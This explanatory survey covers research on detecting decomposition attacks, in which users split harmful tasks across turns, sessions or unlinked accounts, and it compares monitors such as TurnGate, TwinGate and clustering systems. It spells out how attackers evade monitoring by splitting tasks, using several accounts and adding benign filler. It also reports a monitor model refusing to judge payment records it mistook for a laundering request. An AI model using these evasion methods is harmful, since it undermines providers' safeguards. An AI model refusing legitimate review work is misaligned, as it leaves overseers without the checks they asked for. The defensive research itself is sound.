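A sequential monitor rereads the whole conversation each time the user adds a subtask. It judges the first subtask alone, then the first two together, then the first three, until it flags the conversation or the conversation ends. For n subtasks of equal length, this takes up to 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 subtask readings. A task split into seven parts therefore takes up to 28 readings, compared with seven for a stateless monitor, which reads each subtask once. Because of this extra reading, a provider needs a cheap model as the monitor.

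*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, tested this on 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering, each with a version split into harmless-looking subtasks. Without a monitor, the split tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A small monitor model with carefully written instructions reached a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The paper concludes that guarding against such attacks is "surprisingly easy".

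An earlier study of 50 agent tasks, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, had less encouraging results. Its monitors distinguished malicious from benign users with up to 86% accuracy, but accuracy dropped drastically when the researchers mixed unrelated harmless subtasks into the sequence. More capable models were not necessarily better monitors, and neither simple changes to the instructions nor a panel of models reliably helped. The larger study reports that its monitors stayed robust under the same kind of mixing. More careful instructions may explain the difference, but the choice of tasks may also explain it, since sequential monitors have done much worse on other data.

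According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the larger study's scoring credits any flag raised at or before the subtask that makes the harm achievable. A monitor would therefore get full marks on harmful conversations if it flagged each one at the first message, even if nothing in that message justified the flag.

### Stepping in at the right moment

The benchmark therefore also measures when a monitor raises its first flag. It defines a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent takes the action that achieves the overall goal. In one example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The table shows results for monitors running on the open-weight model Gemma 4, each allowed to flag up to 10% of benign conversations. The harmful conversations are based on 582 split tasks from the larger study's collection.

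| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All messages so far, for their combined purpose | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, in the light of all messages so far | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant quotations extracted from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Memory clearly helped, but the 78.4% in the first row shows that many of these conversations contain at least one message that looks suspicious by itself, so they are easier to catch than purely composite harm would be. Each column also uses the threshold that gives its best result, which somewhat overstates how well the monitors perform.

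Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. This is less serious than missing the harm, because an early flag can still prevent it. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, only one was in a conversation with no harmful content up to that point. The rest often fell on preparatory steps. But a provider that blocks at those steps will also block people who would have gone no further. When the researchers rewrote harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most models.

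Judging actions also helps detect prompt injection, where the user's requests are innocent. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action detected it almost perfectly, while the one that looked for a combined purpose did no better than chance.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, train a monitor called TurnGate to find the exact moment to step in. A monitor that reads only the user's questions cannot know how much the model is about to reveal. The same question may be safe if the answer is general and dangerous if it supplies the last missing detail. TurnGate therefore reads each draft answer before the user receives it, along with the conversation so far, and either delivers it or replaces it with a refusal. Its target is:

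t* = the first turn at which the conversation, including the draft answer, is sufficient to achieve the harmful goal

This is the turn that would complete the completion set. In a benign conversation, no such turn exists and TurnGate should never block.

To train the monitor, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The benign ones use the same technical vocabulary, so the monitor cannot succeed by reacting to alarming words. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the correct decision at each turn. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for letting harmless turns through and for blocking at exactly t*, and to penalize it for blocking too early, blocking a benign conversation or missing t*.

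| Monitor | Reads draft answers | Blocked at t* | Blocked earlier | Missed | Benign denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | No | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Untrained monitor, GPT-5.2 | Yes | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| Untrained monitor, Qwen3-4B | Yes | 12.4% | 16.8% | 70.8% | 24.7% |
| TurnGate, Qwen3-4B | Yes | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |

TurnGate misses fewer harmful conversations and refuses fewer benign ones than the sequential monitor, but the table does not show that this is because it reads the answers. The untrained GPT-5.2 monitor also read the answers, and it missed far more harmful conversations than the sequential monitor, though it refused fewer benign ones. Training made the larger difference. With the same small model and the same information, it cut the share of harmful conversations missed from 70.8% to 17.7% and lowered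 the share of benign ones refused.

The benefit of training depends partly on the subject. A version of TurnGate trained only on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of harmful chemistry conversations, while one trained on chemistry missed 11.8%. Repeated attempts also helped an automated attacker that could adapt to refusals, raising its attack success rate from 26% after one round to nearly 68% after five.

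### When the record gets long

Giving a monitor more to read can make its judgement worse. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Claude models as monitors of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays her debts. The researchers added harmless email and file searches to the agent's records, making the longest more than 50,000 tokens (word fragments) long. They paired each malicious record with a benign one that was identical except for the violation.

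The monitors rated suspicion from 1 to 5. In the longest records, the average ratings of malicious and benign twins were almost the same, and beyond 30,000 tokens the monitors sometimes rated the benign twin as more suspicious. A provider that relied on these ratings would stop agents almost at random.

Yang and colleagues split the job between two models. One reads the whole record and lists the relevant facts in a ledger, without judging them. The other reads only the ledger and rates how suspicious the activity is. In the shop, the ledger might list each customer record the agent opened and the address of each email it sent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points between the ratings of malicious and benign records in most of the longest tests. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex tests.

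In one test, the agent commits a small composite harm by splitting a prohibited payment into three smaller ones, with harmless messages in between. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge 80% to 100% of these records, depending on their length, apparently because it took the question as a request to help with money laundering. Asking for a neutral list of facts avoided the refusals, but the list was sometimes so neutral that the second model did not recognise the pattern.

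The researchers also wrote separate instructions for each type of violation that told the first model which facts to extract. Like a separation rule, the ledger therefore requires someone to know in advance which facts could matter in combination.

### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

A user who opens a new chat for each subtask escapes any monitor that reads one conversation at a time. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) instead judge a user's whole history, assuming that the provider can trace every request to the right user.

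A long history may not fit into the monitor's input, so the provider has to select from it. If it selects only the most recent requests, ordinary use soon pushes the important ones out. For example, suppose 20 of a user's 400 requests belong to a harmful task and are spread evenly through the history. The latest 30 requests then include only one or two of those 20.

Brown and colleagues instead use a classifier to score how suspicious each request is, and keep the user's 30 highest-scoring requests in a buffer, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the provider refuses all the user's further requests. In the example, the buffer could hold all 20 harmful requests if the classifier ranked them near the top.

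The ranking is the weak point, because the parts of a split task look harmless by design. The researchers scored monitors on how well they separated harmful from benign cases, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On single requests from split tasks, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 before training on examples of such attacks and 0.76 after. Adding the buffer raised the trained classifier's score only to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger model that is better at reasoning over many examples, the buffer raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86.

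Every monitor tested still raised many false alarms when enough harmless requests were mixed in. One likely reason is that the 30 most suspicious requests from a benign user who sends 400 will look worse than the 30 most suspicious from one who sends 40.

### Clustering requests across accounts

In their 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues no longer assume that the provider knows which accounts belong together. Their monitor looks for related requests anywhere on the platform while the requests are still arriving, whereas Anthropic pieced together the 2025 espionage campaign from separate sessions afterwards. It handles each request in six steps:

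1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the request and its conversation and rates how suspicious they are, from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model converts them into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the closest cluster if the match is good enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
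4. **Accumulate.** The cluster stores its suspicious requests, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by score.
5. **Escalate.** The system calls in a language model if the new request is very suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions.
6. **Judge.** The language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious ones in the cluster, then allows or refuses it.

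A cluster counts as having enough evidence only if a set number of its requests each exceed a minimum score and those scores add up to more than a threshold. Suppose the system refuses single requests at 0.9 and reviews a cluster when its four highest scores total more than 2. Four requests from different accounts, each scoring 0.55, would trigger a review, although none comes close to being refused by itself.

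Comparing requests with clusters keeps the work manageable. If a platform has grouped a million stored conversations into 5,000 clusters, each new request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. The added delay is negligible for about 99% of requests, and the rest have to wait for the language model.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic, in which they hid distributed attacks on cybersecurity exercises among ordinary conversations with coding agents and web assistants. Both monitors in the table use GPT-4.1 mini to judge requests.

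| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The clustering monitor caught more campaigns at the same benign denial rate, or the same number at less than half that rate. The last two rows show this most clearly. But the task gets harder with more benign conversations in the background, and a real platform probably has far more than 100 of them for each harmful one.

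A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests, but by then the attacker may already have most of what they wanted. The researchers therefore also counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal. At the 99th percentile, attackers completed 25.4 steps with clustering and 37.2 with a standard monitor. Part of the improvement reflects a higher catch rate, 85.0% compared with 68.3%, because a missed campaign counts at its full length.

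Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found two main weaknesses:

- Parts of one campaign could land in neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster gathered enough evidence for a prompt review. The monitor now draws on a set of related clusters for each request.
- Ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory and caused false alarms. The monitor now removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious requests.

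The clusters also unexpectedly caught many attackers who tried to get a forbidden answer in a single conversation, because these attackers tended to reuse variants of the same trick across accounts. The monitor became more likely to flag a harmful request when it had more evidence from other sessions, but more evidence from the same conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens. Brown and colleagues still conclude that a determined attacker can hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

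### Grouping requests by their purpose

Clustering by meaning works only if the parts of a harmful task resemble one another. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of parts that don't. Somebody building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in three separate chats. The questions share a purpose but hardly any words, and an ordinary embedding might place each one closer to other people's questions about the same subject than to the other two.

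*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for completely anonymous traffic that uses a model trained to group requests by purpose. Training moves the model's representations of parts of the same harmful task towards each other and towards the representation of the original, undivided request. It uses benign requests only to push harmful representations away. Pulling benign requests together as well made the system much less accurate.

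The system also keeps an untrained copy of the model, which compares requests by their ordinary meaning. Each new request goes through two checks:

1. If the untrained model finds an earlier request with nearly the same meaning, TwinGate repeats the decision it made then.
2. Otherwise, if the trained model places the request close enough to any earlier one, TwinGate blocks it.

The first check keeps TwinGate from mistaking a popular harmless question for a coordinated attack. But if TwinGate wrongly blocks a common question once, it will also refuse everyone who later asks nearly the same thing.

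Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate on tasks held out from its training, taken from a collection of 3.62 million requests. It blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. In one test, the first block came on average at the 2.65th part, so an attacker typically received one or two answers first. Waiting for two related requests instead of one lowered the share of harmful tasks caught from 77% to 73% and delayed the first block to the 3.40th part on average.

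TwinGate uses small models that generate no text, so it handled about 1,700 requests a second on four processors, compared with about 200 for ordinary safety classifiers. Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. One processor can store about 6 million requests, an hour's worth at full speed. When space runs out, the system merges similar entries, which worked nearly as well as unlimited memory as long as there was room for a quarter of all requests. To cover a period with 100 million requests, a platform would therefore need room for 25 million.

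TwinGate held up better than TurnGate against repeated attempts. The same type of automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate, or 18% if it knew the model's exact parameters. Trying more often made little difference. A likely explanation is that TwinGate stores failed attempts, so each one adds to the evidence, while TurnGate judges each conversation afresh. The two experiments used different tasks, though, and TwinGate's training data came from the same attack software. (How such monitors perform when nobody can link the accounts, and what they can never do, is a separate subject.)

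Liao and colleagues also train a small model to find earlier requests with the same purpose, but a language model makes the decision, judging up to five retrieved requests together with the new one. Finding the right requests mattered more than the size of the judge. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, retrieving five requests instead of one raised the share of harmful requests caught from 52.1% to 74.1%. The larger Qwen3-14B caught only 58.5%, though its flags were more often right.

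Liao and colleagues also hid the parts of each task among 50,000 separate requests from real users. A related request still came first in the results 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when the researchers added requests that sounded similar but had a different purpose. Across all the retrieval models tested, the rate under the hardest conditions was only 51% to 62% for harmful requests, compared with 88% to 96% for benign ones.

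| | Brown and colleagues (clustering) | Sun and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups requests by | Meaning | Purpose | Purpose |
| Who or what decides | Language model, in rare cases | Distance to the nearest earlier request | Language model, for every request |
| Harm caught | 65.8% of campaigns | Over 76% of harmful tasks | 74.1% of harmful requests |
| False alarms | 1.47% of benign conversations | Under 0.2% of benign requests | 8.7% of flagged requests |

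The false alarm rates have three different denominators, so they cannot be compared directly. If TwinGate wrongly blocks 0.2% of requests and its errors are independent, it will block at least one request in about 2% of benign ten-request conversations, slightly more than the clustering monitor's 1.47%. The retrieval system's rate depends on how much of its test set was harmful. If half was, the system wrongly flagged about 7% of benign requests.

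### What a 1.47% benign denial rate means

Brown and colleagues' larger test had 27,200 benign conversations and 272 harmful ones. The benign denial rate was 1.47%, so about 400 benign conversations received a refusal. Even if the monitor had refused something in all 272 harmful conversations, about 60% of the conversations with refusals would have been benign.

The proportion gets worse as harmful conversations become rarer. Let p be the share of conversations that are harmful, c the share of those in which the monitor refuses something, and b the benign denial rate. Then:

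share of refusals that are correct = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × b)

At the same rate, a monitor on a platform with ten million benign conversations a day would interrupt 147,000 of them. If there were also 1,000 harmful conversations and the monitor caught them all, fewer than 1% of the interrupted conversations would be harmful. Clustering is still an improvement, because a standard monitor with the same benign denial rate would catch fewer campaigns.

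Many of these refusals may be minor, since a conversation counts as denied after a single refusal and the user may be able to rephrase the request. Banning accounts on the same evidence would do much more damage. The per-user buffer is close to a ban, because it refuses every later request from a flagged user.

The provider could have people check each flag before acting on it. At five minutes per conversation, checking 147,000 flags would take about 12,250 hours a day, or more than 1,500 people on eight-hour shifts. Staff would also have to read private conversations, almost all of them innocent. Liao and colleagues warn that searching users' histories raises problems of consent, retention and access. They present their system as a way to prioritise cases for review, not as a complete defence.

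A second automatic check would be cheaper. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms, 1,470 a day would remain, which a much smaller team could review. But a second language model is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the first, as AI reviewers do elsewhere, and it would probably also clear some of the real attacks. New evidence, such as proof of who controls the flagged accounts, would help more than a second check of the same text.

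## Why request records do not show who combines the answers

Monitoring fails when one party appears as several, because the monitor then records the parts of one task under different names. Separation of duty, such as an office's requirement for three signatures, fails when the signers act as one party. Both the office and a provider that watches for a completion set therefore need to know who is working for whom.

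The monitor described in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) relies on user IDs. For each ID, it keeps an inventory of the harmful components obtained in any session, using a list that experts prepare in advance. Components stay in the inventory permanently, while duplicates and harmless sessions add nothing. Magnet flags a user when the inventory contains a set share of the components of any one attack.

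An inventory like this is meant to catch attackers who open a new session for each part of a task. Across nine models and two harmful goals, Isak and Dressman found an average attack success rate of 18.7% when one message contained every part, 26% when the parts came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. But they assume that the attacker uses only one account. Suppose an attack has six components and Magnet flags any account that collects at least four. An attacker who used three accounts to collect two components each would not be flagged.

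Monitors that read one conversation at a time have the same weakness. In tests by Brown and colleagues, a monitor caught essentially every attack split within a single conversation but only about 20% of those divided among several accounts.

### Two worlds with the same records

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, ask what any monitor could achieve against an attacker whose accounts the provider cannot link. Suppose A, B and C form a completion set, and three unlinked accounts each request one of them. The provider's records fit two different worlds:

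- One principal controls all three accounts and combines the answers on its own computer.
- Three strangers each need one of the answers for ordinary work and never share them.

The wording, order, timing and account details of the requests are identical in both worlds. When the request for A arrives, the monitor therefore has the same information in each world and makes the same decision, assuming any random numbers it uses are also the same. The records still match when the requests for B and then C arrive, so it makes the same decisions about those too. If it allows all three, the harm becomes possible in the first world and nothing bad happens in the second. If it blocks B, it stops an attack in the first world and turns away a legitimate user in the second.

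The argument holds even for the ideal monitor that Sun and colleagues consider, which has unlimited computing power, the platform's entire history, every link between accounts that the provider can detect, and an exact list of what each request provides. Draft answers, suspicion scores and the model's internal computations don't help either, because the provider derives them from the same requests, so they are the same in both worlds. The monitor would need evidence from another source, such as proof of who controls the accounts.

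The two worlds need not be equally likely. If strangers rarely ask for A, B and C within the same hour, the provider may reasonably suspect that one principal sent all three requests, and block one of them. The argument establishes that the records cannot confirm this suspicion or rule it out, but not how often the provider will be wrong. To calculate that, Sun and colleagues also assume that, judging from the records alone, every request for the same piece of a task is equally likely to be the attacker's.

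### The price of stopping one attempt

Suppose an attacker needs A, B and C and requests each once, while legitimate users make 10 requests for A, 4 for B and 25 for C. The provider can stop the attack by blocking any one of the three, and blocking B turns away the fewest legitimate requests. But the provider cannot tell which of the five requests for B is the attacker's. Blocking all five stops the attack and turns away four legitimate requests. Blocking one of the five at random stops the attack one time in five and turns away 0.8 legitimate requests on average. Both approaches turn away an average of four legitimate requests per attack stopped.

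In general, let d be the number of legitimate requests for the least requested piece of a task. Stopping that task with probability r costs at least d × r legitimate requests on average. If the provider wants every task to succeed with probability at most q, it must stop each one with probability at least 1 − q. Adding up the costs over all tasks gives:

B ≥ D × (1 − q)

Here B is the expected number of legitimate requests blocked, and D is the sum of d over all tasks. Rearranging gives the limit for one attempt:

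attack success rate ≥ max(0, 1 − B/D)

The rate in this formula is the success rate of the task most likely to succeed. An ideal monitor can reach the limit by making one random choice for all the tasks: with probability B/D it blocks the piece of each task that takes the least to block, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Choosing separately for each task works less well against an attacker who needs only one success. With two tasks and a 50% chance of blocking, at least one task succeeds 75% of the time under separate choices, compared with 50% under a single choice.

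Sun and colleagues apply the formula to 91 programming tasks that require 365 pieces in total. In the simplest case, there is one legitimate request for each piece, or 365 in all, and stopping a task means blocking at least one of them. D is therefore 91, and stopping every task means blocking 91 of the 365 legitimate requests, or 24.9%. If the provider is willing to block only 1%, B is 3.65 and the attack success rate is at least 96%.

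They also prepared a larger set of 11,393 legitimate requests, with between 10 and 53 for each piece. D rises to 1,998, or 17.5% of the requests. The percentage is lower than before because some pieces are now less popular than others, and the monitor can block the least popular piece of each task. A provider that wanted to stop only a quarter of the tasks could choose those with the least popular pieces and block 2.2% of the requests. These percentages stay the same if requests for every piece grow in proportion.

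The formula also assumes that the attacker has no other route to the harm and that no piece belongs to two tasks. Shared pieces help the provider, since blocking one can disrupt two tasks. When Sun and colleagues made 80% of the pieces shared, the burden of stopping every task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

### Why returning accounts help

The calculation changes if legitimate users return under recognised accounts. Suppose all the legitimate requests for a piece come from one long-standing account, while the attacker uses a new one. The provider can choose one piece of each task and block the first request for that piece from any account the provider has not seen before. The long-standing account has one request blocked, and all its later ones go through.

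With 91 tasks, this rule blocks 91 of the 11,393 legitimate requests, or 0.8%, and stops every attack that makes a single attempt. If the requests stay the same but every legitimate user also arrives under a new account, the rule blocks all 1,998 requests for the chosen pieces, or 17.5%.

Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes. When at most 1% of legitimate requests could be blocked, the median attack success rate was 80%, with a range of 36% to 91% across the middle 90% of groupings. The usefulness of an account's history therefore depends heavily on how real users behave, and most of the legitimate requests blocked come from newcomers. Using that history loses its advantage if attackers can keep trying after a block, because they become increasingly likely to obtain every piece.

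### Ten policies put to the test

Sun and colleagues generated 500 computer security tasks to compare practical monitors with the ideal one, and ran them only in a closed environment. They used nine for development and screened the other 491. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it as a whole, a local model could not complete it alone, and the answers to its separate pieces combined into a program that passed a set of tests. 262 tasks qualified, and the final set contains the 91 whose pieces each had at least ten matching legitimate requests.

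Language models wrote these matching requests, which ask for the same piece of code in a harmless setting. The code produced for each request had to pass the same tests as the code produced for the attacker's. The researchers then rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so that no policy could succeed by recognising a style of writing. They added many ordinary requests as background, mostly from real chatbot conversations.

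A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of the matching legitimate requests and at most 0.5% of the background. The table shows the results when the attacker tried each piece once. The "familiar" tasks resemble those used to tune the policies, while the "new" ones come from task families held back from tuning.

| Policy | Attack success, familiar tasks | Matching requests blocked | Attack success, new tasks | Matching requests blocked |
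|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety classifier (Granite Guardian) | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
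| Ledger of neutral facts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact list of what each request provides | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy that stayed within the limits left an attack success rate of at least 97.6%. Choosing each threshold again with hindsight did not help much on the new tasks. The lowest attack success rate was 96.3% when at most 1% of matching requests could be blocked, and still 60.3% when the limit was 10%.

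The last policy is the most informative because it did not have to interpret requests. The researchers specified exactly which piece each request provides, and the policy blocked any request that would complete a set. The version in the table kept one record for the whole platform. It stopped every attack, but it also treated strangers as a single principal and blocked more than a fifth of the matching legitimate requests. When the policy kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no legitimate requests, but every attack from new accounts succeeded. A reference policy that was also given the identity of whoever combined the answers stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate requests.

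The results for the practical monitors are weaker evidence about those designs. All the language-model judges ran on the same small model and read at most 400 characters of each request, while a typical matching request had 6,362. Nearly all the matching requests opened with background text, so the judges rarely reached the question. TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request. A repaired version read more but still blocked nothing within the limits.

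A separate measurement suggests that monitors better at reading requests would not have solved the problem. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, five of the eight practical monitors scored 0.97 to 0.99 at telling requests for the relevant pieces from ordinary traffic. But when the researchers removed the opening text, all eight scored between 0.49 and 0.54 at telling the original attack requests from the matching legitimate ones.

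### Leakage through combined answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, derive a related trade-off without counting accounts or blocked requests. They measure what an attacker can infer from all the answers together, even if each answer is acceptable by itself. Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before consulting the provider's model, and p′ the probability afterwards. Then:

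leakage = p′ × log(p′/p)

The logarithm measures how far the answers moved the attacker's belief. Multiplying by p′ gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up fairly sure. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as a leak of about 2. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but counts as only 0.02, because the attacker still considers the correct answer very unlikely.

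Glukhov and colleagues tested this on 744 multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge and that safety filters would block if asked directly. A small model could send up to six questions to a larger one before answering. Splitting the forbidden question extracted more information and triggered the filters less often than a common jailbreaking method, which tries to trick the larger model into breaking its rules.

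Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a provider limits the expected leakage from each answer to ε, k answers can leak at most k × ε, plus a term for what related answers reveal only in combination. The limit on each answer cannot depend on earlier answers, because the attacker can ask every question in a fresh conversation. If the extra term is zero, keeping the maximum total at 1 means limiting each answer to 0.1 for ten questions and 0.01 for a hundred. A provider that cannot link accounts does not know how many questions to plan for.

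A provider can limit how much information an answer leaks by giving the real answer with probability t and otherwise returning a harmless reply that contains no information. If the most revealing answer would leak 1 unit and the limit is 0.1, t is 0.1, so legitimate users would get only a tenth of the model's usefulness wherever the provider applied this rule.

A more general theorem shows that an answer can remain very useful if what the user wants to know has little to do with the forbidden knowledge. Users whose questions overlap with that knowledge could lose the most. A cook asking for a recipe would barely notice a good defence, but a chemist whose work overlaps with the forbidden subject would. The chemist is in a similar position to users who make matching requests in Sun and colleagues' model.

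The theorem is hard to apply to a real service because, to set ε, the provider would need to know what possible attackers already believe and how much they could learn from any answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the random replies would work but do not test them on users. Their measure has the advantage of counting partial progress, whereas Sun and colleagues treat a task as either complete or not.

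### Why some monitors did better

Some monitors have improved detection of attacks spread across accounts. Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor outperformed a standard monitor, and TwinGate, in the earlier study by Sun and colleagues, disrupted most harmful tasks while blocking very few benign requests. These results don't contradict the proof because the legitimate traffic was different.

Brown and colleagues instructed their monitor to treat hacking exercises as forbidden, and used ordinary coding and web conversations as benign traffic. TwinGate's benign requests came from general collections of instructions. Some were harmless tasks that the same models had split in the same way as the attacks, so TwinGate could not succeed just by recognising that a task had been split. But neither study paired every piece of an attack with legitimate requests for the same thing. A monitor that can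 tell hacking from ordinary programming may still be unable to tell an attacker from a security engineer who needs the same code.

The formula's assumption also fails when an attacker's requests resemble one another more than legitimate users' requests do. A clustering monitor can then do better than the formula allows.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, took logs of real chatbot conversations and inserted simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts collected answers to train a competing model. Khilar then tried to detect the campaigns from the questions alone, using a monitor that looked for groups of accounts whose questions shifted in the same direction. The monitor raised an alarm only if a group stood out more than the most coordinated groups of ordinary users had in earlier weeks.

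In a final test on 17 weeks of logs not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none in the development data. The simple campaigns stood out because all their questions came from the same collection of practice problems.

These results came from small groups of users, where the 50 accounts were 14% to 50% of the total. When they were 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. On a platform with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%. The monitor also mistook legitimate groups for campaigns. When three or ten accounts ran a standard mathematics test through the model, an early version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks.

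Khilar proves a limit that applies when legitimate groups sometimes behave exactly like a campaign. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then:

share of campaigns detected ≤ α/π

If a group like this appears in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the provider can detect at most 10% of campaigns. As in the two-worlds argument, better analysis of the questions cannot raise this limit.

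### From constructed requests to real traffic

The proof by Sun and colleagues applies wherever its assumptions hold, but the 17.5% figure is not a forecast for any real platform. Their tasks all involve programming, and they kept only those whose pieces a model would answer separately. Real attackers may be less careful, and a provider can block a request that looks suspicious on its own without knowing who sent the others.

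The matching legitimate requests are an even larger uncertainty. The researchers made sure that every piece had at least ten such requests, but nobody has measured how often real users ask for the same things as attackers, or whether they do so from long-standing accounts. Public logs don't show who later combines the answers. When Sun and colleagues used only one matching request per attack request, the monitor with a running summary lowered the success rate of single attack attempts on new tasks to 40%.

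Providers can also link some accounts, as Anthropic did in the Alibaba case. Even partial links may make monitoring much more effective. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it identified 96% to 100% of the whole campaign, although this test used thresholds chosen with hindsight and assumed the campaign's size was known.

The policy with the exact list blocked 25.5% of matching requests on the new tasks, but this was a much smaller share of all legitimate traffic. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, matching requests made up 5% of legitimate traffic, so the policy blocked 1.3% of the total. In another they made up only 0.06%, and the same policy would have blocked less than 0.02%. A provider might accept blocking that many requests to prevent a few very serious harms, although a quarter of the requests from people who need those pieces for their work would still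 fail. Each task added to the list would increase the number of blocked requests, since each has pieces that other people use.

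## Verified identity and control over what can be combined

To get past the limits of request monitoring, a provider must either gather information that is not in the requests or restrict what people can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues list measures of both kinds. Verified identity, payment records and costs for new accounts help show which requests serve the same principal, while narrow permissions, sandboxes and controlled release limit what a principal can assemble or run. All these measures make access harder for some legitimate users.

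### Verified access

Some providers reserve their riskiest capabilities for people who have verified their identity. OpenAI began doing this in February 2026 with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

Individual members must pass a government ID check and identity checks like those banks run on new customers. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they have also had to log in with a key stored on a physical device since 1 September 2026. Those who don't get only standard access to ChatGPT. Organisations fill in a form saying who they are, who their contact person is and how they plan to use the access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*,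 which invites vetted companies and security practitioners to apply for its most capable models, says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Anthropic has taken a similar approach in biology. When it tightened its safeguards against help with weapons in May 2025, it allowed exemptions for vetted customers whose legitimate research the filters would otherwise block.

Verification lets a provider combine the records of several accounts that belong to one person and apply stricter rules to unverified users. If most security engineers who need a sensitive piece of code have verified accounts, the provider can refuse it to everyone else while turning away fewer legitimate users. Those still turned away would be students, hobbyists and independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them, and people who lack an accepted ID.

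Verified people can still pool their answers, just as separate employees can collude. The size of OpenAI's programme shows that people want access, but it doesn't measure how much misuse the checks prevent.

### When an account stops standing for a person

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials saying that attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a model, and a reseller sells access through accounts it controls.

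*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes such sellers in a Beijing office building. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. A provider that knows who registered an account may therefore still not know who is sending the requests.

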